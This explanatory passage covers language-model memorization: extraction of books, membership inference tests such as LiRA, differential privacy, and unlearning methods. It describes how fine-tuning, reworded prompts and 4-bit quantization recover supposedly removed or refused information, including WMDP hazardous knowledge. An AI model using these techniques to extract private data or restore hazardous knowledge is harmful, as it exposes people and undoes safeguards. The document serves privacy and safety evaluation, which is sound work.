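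When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Haruki Murakami's novels and tested them on other authors, average coverage was 48.5%. Runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the covered text, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%, or roughly 3% of an average book. But in GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of *Coraline* and 44% of *The Hunger Games*.

Murakami's novels don't contain the text of *Coraline*, so the models can't have learned it during fine-tuning. To find out why fine-tuning had this effect, Liu and colleagues repeated it with other texts and tested the resulting models on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as Murakami's. Machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs. The task was the same each time, so learning to expand summaries can't be the whole explanation.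 The researchers think that training on text the model had probably seen before made other memorized text accessible again. That is plausible, but the comparison used only one test book.

They also tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta has released in versions from before and after it was trained to follow instructions. Coverage was 92% in the original version and fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the instruction-following version. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami raised coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Training the model to follow instructions had evidently made the text harder to extract without removing most of it.

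If a model had memorized a web page with Ms Lindqvist's number but didn't normally reveal it, a company that fine-tuned the model on its transcripts from other customers might make the number easier to extract. The book experiments don't test this, but Liu and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar effect with personal information.

The fine-tuned models also often produced text from a different part of the book than the prompt described. For GPT-4o, 40% of matching runs longer than 20 words came from elsewhere in the book. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. A user may therefore receive memorized text without asking for it.

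The three models tended to reproduce the same books, and largely the same words, which suggests that their developers used much of the same training data. The source of the books is less certain. The models could have learned many of the passages from web pages. When the researchers searched two large collections of web text, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of runs longer than 150 words were missing. A search for exact matches failed to find about 90% of the longest runs, which on its own would suggest that the developers used complete copies of the books.

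### From output to storage

Suppose a model on a computer with no internet connection produces most of a novel from a six-token prompt. The text can come only from the prompt, the program that picks the tokens, or the weights. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry about 100 bits, whereas a novel of 80,000 words would need 80,000 bits even at one bit per word. The program contains only general rules for picking tokens and perhaps some chapter headings, so the rest of the information must be in the weights. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann make the same point in writing that a model is "not a magical portal", a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote.

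The argument doesn't apply to a product that can search the web or look up documents, because the product could copy the passage from a source it finds. Huang and colleagues also found that a model reproduces a memorized passage partly from its general knowledge of language, so reproducing a passage doesn't mean that the weights store every word separately.

AI companies and some scholars object that a model contains only statistical relationships, which it uses to generate each output anew. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models don't store copies of the information they learn from. Haviv and colleagues developed the objection in a 2026 paper, *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, which Lemley and Cooper summarize and criticize. The paper argues that extracted text depends too much on the prompt and the researcher's prior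 knowledge to prove that the model itself encodes it. It compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan contains information about what the person saw, but a separate system has to infer a recognizable picture from it.

Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no such separate system, because the model under study generates the text itself. Training determines whether the model has memorized the text, and the prompt affects whether the model outputs it. A properly controlled test also rules out the prompt as the source of the text.

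Lemley and Cooper accept that a model learns statistical relationships, but they consider this description too general to settle anything. When a model has strongly memorized a passage, it gives nearly all the probability to one continuation at each step. Relationships that specific are a way of storing the passage. They also reject the idea that information must be arranged like an ordinary file to count as stored.

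Cooper and Lemley's reply is convincing for *Harry Potter*, where a few words are enough to extract the whole book. Both have a stake in the debate, because Cooper co-wrote most of the book studies that support the argument and Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the copyright cases. But Liu and colleagues, a separate group using a different method, also concluded that the models had stored the books.

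The objection is stronger when the prompt supplies more of the text. Llama 3.1 70B produced much of *Beloved* only when the prompt contained hundreds of tokens of the novel. The weights must still hold something specific to those passages, because equally long prompts from a book outside the training data produced nothing comparable. But they may hold only enough to continue the text for someone who already has the preceding pages. Extraction tests can't determine whether that counts as a copy, which is a legal question.

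## Testing a model before release, and what a clean result means

Suppose a hospital lets a software company train a model on the records of 50,000 patients to predict which patients will need to come back within a month. The company's staff work inside a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse the records but can't copy anything out. The company then asks to take the weights file away so it can sell the model to other hospitals. A reviewer has to decide whether to allow this.

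*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) calls this step the release review, or airlock. The reviewer asks whether the people who receive an output could use it to learn about individual patients. If the model goes to one hospital with similar controls, the reviewer can consider what that hospital knows and can do, but if the company plans to publish it, the reviewer has to consider what anybody could do. Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report DARE UK* lists other reasons people ask to export models, such as letting outsiders reproduce a study. It recommends keeping such releases to the minimum that research needs.

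### Why the usual checks don't fit a model

Secure environments have long checked statistics before releasing them. A checker given a table of patients by diagnosis and postcode can reject any cell that covers fewer than, say, ten people. A weights file has no such cells, because each weight can depend on all 50,000 patients in the training data.

According to studies that Brännvall and colleagues summarize, there is also no agreed standard for how much risk in a model is acceptable. Interviews at twenty secure environments found no guidelines or mature tools for assessing a model.

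A few checks are easy. Some kinds of model contain their training records by design. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction for a new patient by looking up the records of similar past patients, so releasing the model releases those records too. GRAIMATTER, a set of recommendations for secure environments, advises against releasing such models. It also suggests checking that the model file is far smaller than the training data. That would catch a full copy of the data, but a few dozen patients' records could fit unnoticed into the file of a large neural network.

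### Comparing models with and without one patient

To judge the risk to one patient, the reviewer needs to know the model's leakage, meaning how much the model depends on that patient's data. The company could train a second model without the patient's record, and the reviewer could check whether the first model reveals anything about the patient that the second doesn't. The draft European guidelines on anonymisation describe the same comparison.

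A test for memorized patient data should distinguish personal information from general medical knowledge. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A good model should predict tuberculosis, and could do so without having trained on that patient's record. But if the record listed only high blood pressure and knee pain, a model might still predict tuberculosis because the training data included this patient's diagnosis. That prediction would reveal the diagnosis.

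Repeating the comparison for every patient would take 50,000 extra training runs. Membership inference approximates it for many patients at once. The best-known method is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed. For Mr Ek, it works like this:

1. The tester trains many reference models of the same design as the hospital's model, each on a random half of the available records. About half of these models therefore train on Mr Ek's record.
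2. The tester notes the probability p that each reference model gives to what really happened to Mr Ek, and converts it to a score, φ = log(p/(1 − p)). The conversion makes the scores roughly follow a normal distribution.
3. The tester calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models that trained on his record (μ_in and σ_in) and from those that didn't (μ_out and σ_out).
4. The tester gets Mr Ek's score from the model under review, φ_obs, and calculates the likelihood ratio

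Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ_out²)

where N is the height of the normal curve at that score. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attack flags Mr Ek's record as training data.

Suppose the reference models trained on his record have an average score of 3 (a probability of about 95%) and the others average 0 (50%), with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the model under review gives the true outcome a probability of 95%, its score is 2.94 and Λ is about 76. For a patient with a routine illness, nearly every model might give the true outcome 95%, with or without the record, so the same score would give a ratio of about 1. Early attacks applied one threshold to everybody's prediction error, so they couldn't distinguish these two patients.

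A ratio of 76 multiplies the odds that Mr Ek was in the training data by 76, so the resulting probability depends on how likely he was to be there in the first place. The probability rises from 50% to 99% if half the people the attacker is considering were in the training data, and from 1% to 43% if only one in a hundred was.

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) traces the idea of reference models to Shokri and colleagues and describes LiRA as the main benchmark for newer attacks. Training reference models takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most of their datasets, which was feasible because one small image classifier took six minutes to train. A version that needs less computation uses only models that didn't train on the record, and checks whether the tested model's score is unusually high compared with theirs. Even that is often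 impractical for large language models. Brännvall and colleagues cite an evaluation of five simpler attacks, which in most settings did little better than guessing whether a text had been in a model's training data.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

Testers who report only an attack's average accuracy can miss serious harm. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people completely while the second is practically useless.

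"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate. This is the share of training records the attack flags when its threshold is strict enough that it wrongly flags very few other records. On a standard collection of photographs, an older attack based only on prediction error was right 59% of the time, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified none of the training images. The paper's own attack, LiRA, identified 8.4% of them at that rate. In a test with 25,000 training images and 25,000 others, LiRA would correctly flag about 2,100 images and wrongly flag 25. On a small language model, LiRA's true positive rate was only 1.4% at the same false positive rate.

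In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that these attacks are a weak threat under realistic conditions. They set out five conditions that an attack must meet to be a genuine threat, including that it works on a model that isn't overfitted. None of the attacks they reviewed met all five. They warn that developers who use these attacks to measure privacy may overestimate the risk and give up accuracy for protection they don't need.

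An attacker who wants to know whether Mr Ek was a patient must also already have much of his record. A successful attack may therefore make the practical danger look greater than it is. When the attack fails, a few patients may still be exposed without the test being able to detect them.

### What a test on 1,000 records can miss

Brännvall and colleagues work through a test on 1,000 training records, using an attack that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the model leaks nothing, the tester should still expect one flag on average, with an 8.0% chance of at least three and a 1.9% chance of at least four. The usual rule accepts only results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the tester needs at least four flags to show leakage.

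Now suppose the model exposes a few of these patients, and the attack flags all of them. With one exposed patient, the total reaches four only 8% of the time, because three false alarms also have to occur. This rises to 26% with two exposed patients and 63% with three. A model that exposes two patients would therefore pass this test about three times out of four.

The tester doesn't know how many exposed patients the sample will contain. Brännvall and colleagues therefore calculate a detection limit, the smallest share of exposed records that the test would detect 95% of the time. The table assumes that the attack flags every exposed record.

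| Records tested | False positive rate | Flags needed | Detection limit | Number of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 16 | 1.31% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.67% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 2 | 0.46% | 5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16 | 0.13% | 13 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 118 | 0.036% | 36 |

A larger test can detect exposure when a smaller share of patients is affected, but it can miss a larger number of people because it also produces more false alarms, which make exposed patients harder to distinguish. A weaker attack also raises the detection limit. For the test on 1,000 records, the limit rises from 0.67% to 1.35% if the attack flags half of the exposed records, and to 6.8% if it flags a tenth.

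After the test, the tester can calculate how much leakage the result still allows. Take the simplest case, in which the attack never produces a false alarm and flags none of n training records. If it would flag a share q of all such records, the probability of seeing no flags is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

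For 1,000 records, the bound is 0.30%. If those records were a random sample from the hospital's 50,000 patients, the same attack might still identify up to 150 people. If the attack catches only one exposed patient in ten, up to 1,500 could be exposed.

For one patient tested once, n is 1 and the bound is 95%. A clean result across 1,000 patients is therefore very weak evidence about Mr Ek, especially if his record is unusual. Brännvall and colleagues cite an experiment from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) in which the attack identified 4% of all records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

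The false positive rate can also differ between patients. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) reports that using a single threshold for everyone's scores can hide large differences in this rate. With an overall rate of 0.1%, an attack may therefore wrongly flag a few patients often and many others never.

### Treating the test as a measuring instrument

Brännvall and colleagues distinguish three types of evidence about leakage. Formal evidence is a mathematical proof that leakage stays below a stated limit. Empirical evidence comes from attacks such as LiRA. Indirect evidence includes documents about how the company trained the model and warning signs such as much better accuracy on training records than on new ones. Indirect evidence takes little effort to gather, but it doesn't measure leakage or establish a limit on it.

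One proposal is for testers to validate attacks the way laboratories validate measuring instruments. A test report would state the detection limit, any systematic error and the uncertainty of the result. European rules on drug residues in farm animals, for example, allow a screening method to miss at most 5% of the samples that break the limit, but nothing comparable exists for attacks on models.

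The strength of an attack can depend heavily on how the tester runs it. In one of Brännvall's experiments, an attack with 64 reference models identified 12.9% of training records at a false positive rate of 1%. With eight reference models, it identified 9.2% or 2.7%, depending on how the tester estimated the spread of the scores. A reviewer who saw only the 2.7% result would underestimate how many training records an attacker could identify.

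The records used for comparison can also distort the result. In eight published datasets for testing attacks on large models, researchers could separate training data from other data without using the model, and did so better than the attacks. The two groups differed in other ways, so a successful attack might have detected those differences rather than leakage. The hospital can avoid this problem by setting aside a random group of patients before training starts.

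Validating a test requires cases in which the leakage is known. Anonymeter, a tool for testing artificial datasets, was itself tested by copying a known share of real records into such datasets and checking whether the measured risk rose with that share. The risk measured by one of the tool's three attacks didn't rise on two of the datasets. To check an attack on a trained model, the tester can add canaries to the training data, which are invented records so unusual that the model is likely to expose them. If the attack misses the canaries, its failure to find real patients is little evidence that the model doesn't expose them.

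The call for validation is sensible, but the comparison with laboratories has limits. A chemist can buy a sample with a known concentration of a drug, and the next sample will behave in much the same way. A tester who plants canaries has to assume that they resemble the records of real patients at risk. An attack may also work differently on another model or dataset, so the tester would need to check the method again for each new kind of release. Brännvall and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties but don't test a solution in their position paper.

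### What reviewers do now

Findata, the Finnish authority for the secondary use of health data, asks anyone who wants to export a model to complete a 28-question form. The questions cover the model's design, training data, intended use and privacy protections, and one is whether the applicant has tested the model's resistance to attacks. The reviewer therefore receives mostly indirect evidence.

SACRO-ML, a set of open-source tools for secure environments, warns about risky settings before training and runs attacks, including LiRA, afterwards. The paper describing the tools doesn't report confidence intervals, so reviewers can learn little from it about how much a clean result could have missed.

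Indirect evidence can still help a reviewer decide where to look. If a classifier is far more accurate on its training records than on new ones, a simple attack can use the difference to guess which records it was trained on. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the ratio of a model's error on new data to its error on training data was strongly related to LiRA's success. But this ratio is an average, so a few exposed patients may barely affect it. A large training set also reduces the risk, although the University of Helsinki's *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?* reports that practically eliminating it this way would take unrealistically large datasets.

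### Testing a model of health records

Tonekaboni and colleagues ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on a public collection of de-identified hospital records. The model treats a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes and predicts the codes that come next.

In one test, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a training patient's record, removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition, and generated many continuations. They flagged the patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the sensitive diagnosis. When the prompt contained only basic details such as age, they flagged nobody. With 50 codes in the prompt, they flagged 162 patients for substance abuse, 58% of them correctly, and 202 for mental health conditions, 72% of them correctly.

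A correct prediction doesn't prove that the model memorized the patient. One prompt that led to a diagnosis of HIV included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. Such a count is common in people with HIV, so the model could have inferred the diagnosis. Another prompt gave more reason to suspect memorization. It described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was soon discharged from the emergency department. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations, although nothing in the prompt clearly indicated it.

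To distinguish memorization from medical inference, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. They treat a diagnosis that disappears after a small change in age as a sign of memorization. In the two examples they discuss in detail, the predictions stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that the model was using general patterns. This test isn't conclusive, because the real frequency of many conditions also changes with age. Retraining the model without the patient would give a clearer answer, but each suspicious case would require a separate training run.

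The team also ran a membership inference test on 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data. Training records scored slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The attack used only the model's ratings of the least likely codes in each record, without any reference models. The result is mildly reassuring about this model, but a stronger attack might have found more.

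Prompts with diagnoses that appeared only once in the training data produced two cases that worried the researchers. But the rare diagnoses themselves strongly suggested the sensitive conditions, so these cases don't prove memorization either. The tests can help find patients whose records need closer examination, but they don't establish a limit on what an attacker could learn.

### Setting a limit with differential privacy

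Differential privacy provides such a limit by restricting the training procedure. Let D be the hospital's data, D′ the same data without one patient, and A the training procedure. Training includes random choices, so the same data can produce many different models, each with some probability. The procedure is differentially private if, for every possible D, every patient and every set S of possible models,

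Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must be true with D and D′ exchanged. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one patient's data can change the probabilities. The second parameter, δ, allows a very small probability that this limit fails.

The formula applies to a membership test. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attack to flag Mr Ek. The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate for his record, and the probability on the right is its false positive rate. If ε is 1, δ is negligible and the false positive rate is 0.1%, no attack can correctly flag him more than 0.27% of the time. If ε is 8, the formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because a rate can't exceed 100%.

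Epsilon also limits how much the hospital's use of Mr Ek's record can change an attacker's belief about him. The odds can grow by a factor of at most e^ε.

| ε | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.97% |

Brännvall and colleagues summarize guidance from NIST, which considers values below 1 reasonable. According to the guidance, many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and those near the top of this range don't always give meaningful protection.

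Developers usually obtain the guarantee by capping how much each example can change the weights in a training step and adding random noise to every step. The noise hides individual patients but makes rare medical patterns harder to learn. In the house-number experiment that Feldman cites, the method lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that in machine learning, acceptable accuracy usually requires an ε so large that the guarantee means little.

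The guarantee also depends on the unit of privacy, which is whatever D′ leaves out. If D′ leaves out one record and ε = 1, a patient with ten records has a guarantee of only ε = 10. The hospital should therefore count all of a patient's records as one unit, although this requires more noise for the same ε. Even then, the records of Mr Ek's relatives could reveal something about an inherited disease, because the guarantee limits only what his own data adds.

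In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, and described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. This protects a phone number that appears in one sequence, but gives much less protection to one that appears in hundreds. Google said the model performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The Llama model from which researchers extracted *Harry Potter* has 70 times as many weights as VaultGemma.

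A large ε doesn't prove that a model leaks, because ε is an upper limit that covers the worst possible data and a very capable attacker. Testers can attack a differentially private model, usually with canaries, to estimate how much it leaks in practice. The result is a lower limit on ε. If it is higher than the promised ε, the developers have made a mistake in the code or the calculation.

### When nobody can recall the weights

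If the software company keeps the model on its own servers and sells only predictions, it can respond to a better published attack by returning less detailed answers, retraining the model or withdrawing it. But users keep the answers they already have, and they can evade query limits by opening more accounts. One AI provider reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had made more than 16 million exchanges with its models to imitate them.

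Someone who has the weights can also examine them directly. LiRA doesn't do this, and in theory it would help a membership attack only a little. It may help other attacks more. Researchers have reconstructed a significant part of the training data of some classifiers from their weights, so a model that passes a membership test could still be vulnerable to reconstruction.

A better attack can also overturn a clean result. Carlini and colleagues' image classifier would have passed a test with the older attack, which identified none of its training images at the strict threshold. An owner who had published the weights on that basis would have had no remedy once LiRA, the better attack, appeared.

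A tester can allow for some future improvement in attacks by giving the attacker more information or computing power than is realistic. This covers attackers with better resources, but not necessarily those with better methods. The limit from differential privacy covers both, because nothing that anyone calculates from the weights can weaken it. Its strength depends on the implementation, the unit of data it protects and the value of ε. If ε is large, the reviewer has to rely on attack tests again.

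The hospital should run those tests before it deletes the training records, because nobody can repeat the comparison without them. If a failed attack is the only good evidence that the model is safe, the reviewer would do better to refuse the export and let the company sell predictions through a service it can still shut down.

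## Removing information after training

If an extraction test shows that the phone company's model can recite Maria Lindqvist's number, the company will want to remove the number from the weights. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information but can still do everything else. Researchers call the data to be removed the "forget set" and the data to be kept the "retain set".

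### Training again without the record

Exact unlearning means deleting a record from the training data and training a new model on the rest. The new model never trains on the record, so nobody has to search its weights for traces of it. Retraining is usually too expensive for large language models, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*.

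Retraining also fails if Ms Lindqvist's number survives in a reworded transcript or in the base model.

Approximate unlearning methods use less computation than exact unlearning but have the same target, a model that matches one never trained on the record. They adjust the finished weights with a short round of further training. In the phone company's one-weight model, training on both customers gave a weight of 0.43, and training on the second customer alone would have given 0.19. A perfect method for removing the first customer would change 0.43 to 0.19 without retraining from scratch.

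### What the approximate methods change

Gradient ascent runs training backwards, shifting each weight in the direction that increases the model's error on the forget set. It has no built-in rule for when to stop. One reversed step on the first customer lowers the weight from 0.43 to 0.13, already past the target of 0.19. A second step lowers it to −0.31, and the model then gives a customer who called twice a 35% chance of renewing, compared with 59% if it had never trained on the first customer's record.

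In a large model, unchecked gradient ascent can destroy far more than the forget set. One model that Wang and colleagues tested scored zero on questions about the news articles it should have forgotten, and also zero on the articles it should have kept. Developers therefore usually minimize a combination of two errors:

−(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

Here α sets how strongly to protect the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a more stable variant of gradient ascent that makes the unwanted answers less likely than they are in a reference copy of the model. Other variants train the model on wrong answers or reward it for plausible alternatives.

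All these methods can change weights anywhere in the model, but developers measure progress by the model's output. A change that blocks the answer just before it is output improves the score as much as one that erases the stored information, and it may be much easier to reach through training.

Another approach redirects the model's internal states. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with a widely used set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU changes weights in a few layers so that hazardous text produces disturbed activations there, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. When the model processes hazardous text, later layers then receive input they can't use, but their own weights are unchanged, including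 any that help store the hazardous knowledge.

RMU lowered scores on the hazardous questions and mostly preserved general ability. But *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, concluded that the method works mainly by flooding the model's internal states with "junk" on hazardous topics. Removing the junk mostly reversed the effect.

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests by rewarding them for declining, which shifts the weights until a refusal becomes the most probable reply. This training doesn't target the facts, so there is little reason to expect it to remove them. Unusual wording or a little further fine-tuning can get past a refusal, much as fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought back passages from other authors' books.

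### Retraining on some facts and testing others

By 2024, several researchers had recovered information that models had supposedly forgotten, but it was often unclear whether their methods had uncovered the information or retaught it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that distinguishes the two much more clearly.

They start from a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer only if

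I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If Ms Lindqvist's number had ended in 7 instead of 2, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way. Someone who inspected them would have no better than a chance of telling which digit was the real one.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They collect facts that the model has learned and that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They apply an unlearning method to all of these facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Because the retraining data doesn't contain the answers to the test questions, any answers that the model recovers must have stayed in its weights after unlearning.

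They tried RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers, mainly on a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. Each method had to keep at least 95% of the model's accuracy on other tasks. The researchers retrained on 628 questions at a time and tested on 157, and measured

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

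The rate was at least 88% for every method and each of the four datasets.

This measure slightly overstates the recovery, because the questions have four options and a model that knows nothing would get about 25% right. Suppose the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, which is a recovery rate of 88%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores to account for guessing lowers the rate to 81%, which would still mean that most of the knowledge remained.

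Two further experiments support this interpretation. In one, Deeb and Roger used a dataset of invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never seen any of these people and retrained it on some of the birth years. Its best score on the others was 31.2%, not far above chance, so retraining taught it very little about birth years outside the retraining data.

In the other experiment, the researchers built a model that they knew contained hidden information. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it was 98% accurate. Then they froze those layers and made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 32%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Retraining on some of those birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 92%, so the test can detect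 hidden knowledge when it is known to be there.

Even when the researchers applied the unlearning method RMU so aggressively that the model's accuracy on unrelated questions fell to about 25%, retraining still recovered much of the information RMU was meant to remove. Unlearning can therefore badly damage a model and still leave much of that information in its weights.

A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret than a high one, because retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest if the method hid each fact in a different way. The test also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as writing code.

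Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety does not always require removing information. A company that keeps its model on its own servers may only need to make Ms Lindqvist's number very hard to reach. If it gives the weights to someone else, that person can change them, so hiding the number offers much less protection.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

Shone and Dunlap's work on individual neurons includes a case study of unlearning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 publicly available unlearned versions of models. They used WMDP-cyber, the 1,987 cybersecurity questions from Li and colleagues' benchmark. The models' accuracy on the standard test had dropped towards chance, while their general performance held up.

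Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first for more than half of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Random guessing would put the right answer first for about a quarter of them.

A model that never trained on the hazardous material might guess some of those answers from general knowledge of computing. A comparison with such a model would show how many. The other nine models may still retain hazardous information that this measurement misses.

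The study found two mechanisms behind the low scores. The methods that did best on the standard test behaved like a planted trigger. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but remained only weakly active on other text. Their activity added noise that disrupted how the model calculated its answer without removing the underlying knowledge. This resembles the earlier description of RMU as flooding the model with junk.

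With gradient ascent, NPO and two other methods, the models instead seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end of the network. These methods also damaged the models more broadly, affecting how they handled other text as well as cybersecurity.

In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia reports that a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 were enough for a partial recovery. Restoring these neurons probably removed an obstruction rather than putting knowledge back. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get even one fact wrong, so a few dozen are unlikely to have held the answers to a large set of questions. The burst of activity in the altered neurons also fits this explanation.

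The study didn't test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and its results don't prove that removal is impossible. But Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that really erased the information might score worse on today's tests, because hazardous knowledge is entangled with ordinary knowledge that a model must keep to score well. They suggest keeping hazardous information separate from the start of training instead.

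### Rounding the weights

Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. The compressed model uses less memory and costs less to run, but quantization can also bring back information that seemed to have been removed.

Wang and colleagues give a standard rounding formula. For a weight w in a block of weights,

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ)

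Δ = (largest absolute weight in the block) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the gap between the values that a weight can take after rounding. With 4 bits, the divisor is 7. If the largest weight in the block is 0.70, the gap is 0.10.

Suppose one weight in this block is 0.43 and unlearning lowers it to 0.41. Rounding to 4 bits turns both values into 0.40, which erases the effect of unlearning on this weight. With 8 bits, the rounding levels are about 0.0055 apart, so the two values remain different, at 0.430 and 0.408.

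Rounding doesn't erase every change made by unlearning, and it enlarges some. If unlearning had lowered a weight from 0.46 to 0.44, rounding to the nearest 0.10 would turn those values into 0.50 and 0.40. Rounding this way removes a change of 0.02 for about four weights in five and increases it to 0.10 for the rest. The compressed model is therefore a rough approximation of the unlearned model, not a copy of the original.

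Wang and colleagues argue that this roughness is enough to undo unlearning, because unlearning tends to work only within a narrow range of weight values. Small changes to the weights can move the model out of that range, but they have much less effect on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

One benchmark tests whether a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights can be made to forget some BBC news articles and keep others. At full precision, the unlearned models retained on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the articles they were meant to forget. After their weights were rounded to 4 bits, they retained about 54% on average.

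Rounding uses only the model's weights, so it can't add information about the articles. But part of the increase may reflect recovered general ability. In one model unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term, rounding raised the score from 27.1 to 50.9 on the forgotten articles and from 23.1 to 45.8 on the retained ones. The unlearning had damaged the model's knowledge of both sets, and rounding partly restored it.

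The effect also depends on how the developer stores the model. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested unlearning with LoRA adapters on an eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model. Four of their seven methods initially made the model forget most of the target material. The table shows the model's accuracy on that material before and after simulated 4-bit rounding of the adapter.

| Method | Before rounding | After rounding to 4 bits |
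|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8% | 26.2% |
| SCRUB | 3.7% | 21.2% |
| SalUn | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| GradDiff | 0.8% | 15.1% |

SCRUB and GradDiff combine gradient ascent with methods that protect other knowledge, while SalUn mainly changes the weights that matter most to the forget set. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed, so general repair can't explain the recovery in this experiment. However, Khan and Sohel found no such recovery when they merged the adapter into the main model before rounding to 4 bits. Test results for one version of a model therefore may not hold for another.

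Their claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless deserves less confidence. They report zero accuracy at 8 bits for every method, including NPO, even though the NPO model scored 63.6% on the target material before rounding. Rounding to 8 bits changes the weights much less than rounding to 4, so it shouldn't erase knowledge that survives at 4 bits. A fault in the simulation seems a more likely cause of the zeros.

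Both groups tried to make unlearning survive compression. Wang and colleagues simulated the rounding during unlearning and changed only the layers that matter most to the forget set. In the example above, this lowered the post-rounding score on the unlearned articles from 50.9 to 33.0. Khan and Sohel's method kept accuracy on the forget set below 5% at every precision, but the model also lost nearly everything else in the test. Its accuracy on the retain set was about 4.5%, compared with over 50% for the four methods in the table.

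### Asking the question another way

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tests how well unlearned models withstand questions reworded to draw out the answer. Microsoft Research publicized the study in November 2026 in a post called *Forgotten, or just hidden?*.

In one study, researchers trained a Llama model with three billion weights on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They then tried to make it forget two of these authors, who accounted for 40 of the questions. The standard measure, Forget Quality, compares an unlearned model's behaviour with that of a model trained without the material to be forgotten, and a score near 1 means the two are very similar. Three unlearning methods scored above 0.9, and another, RMU, scored 0.765.

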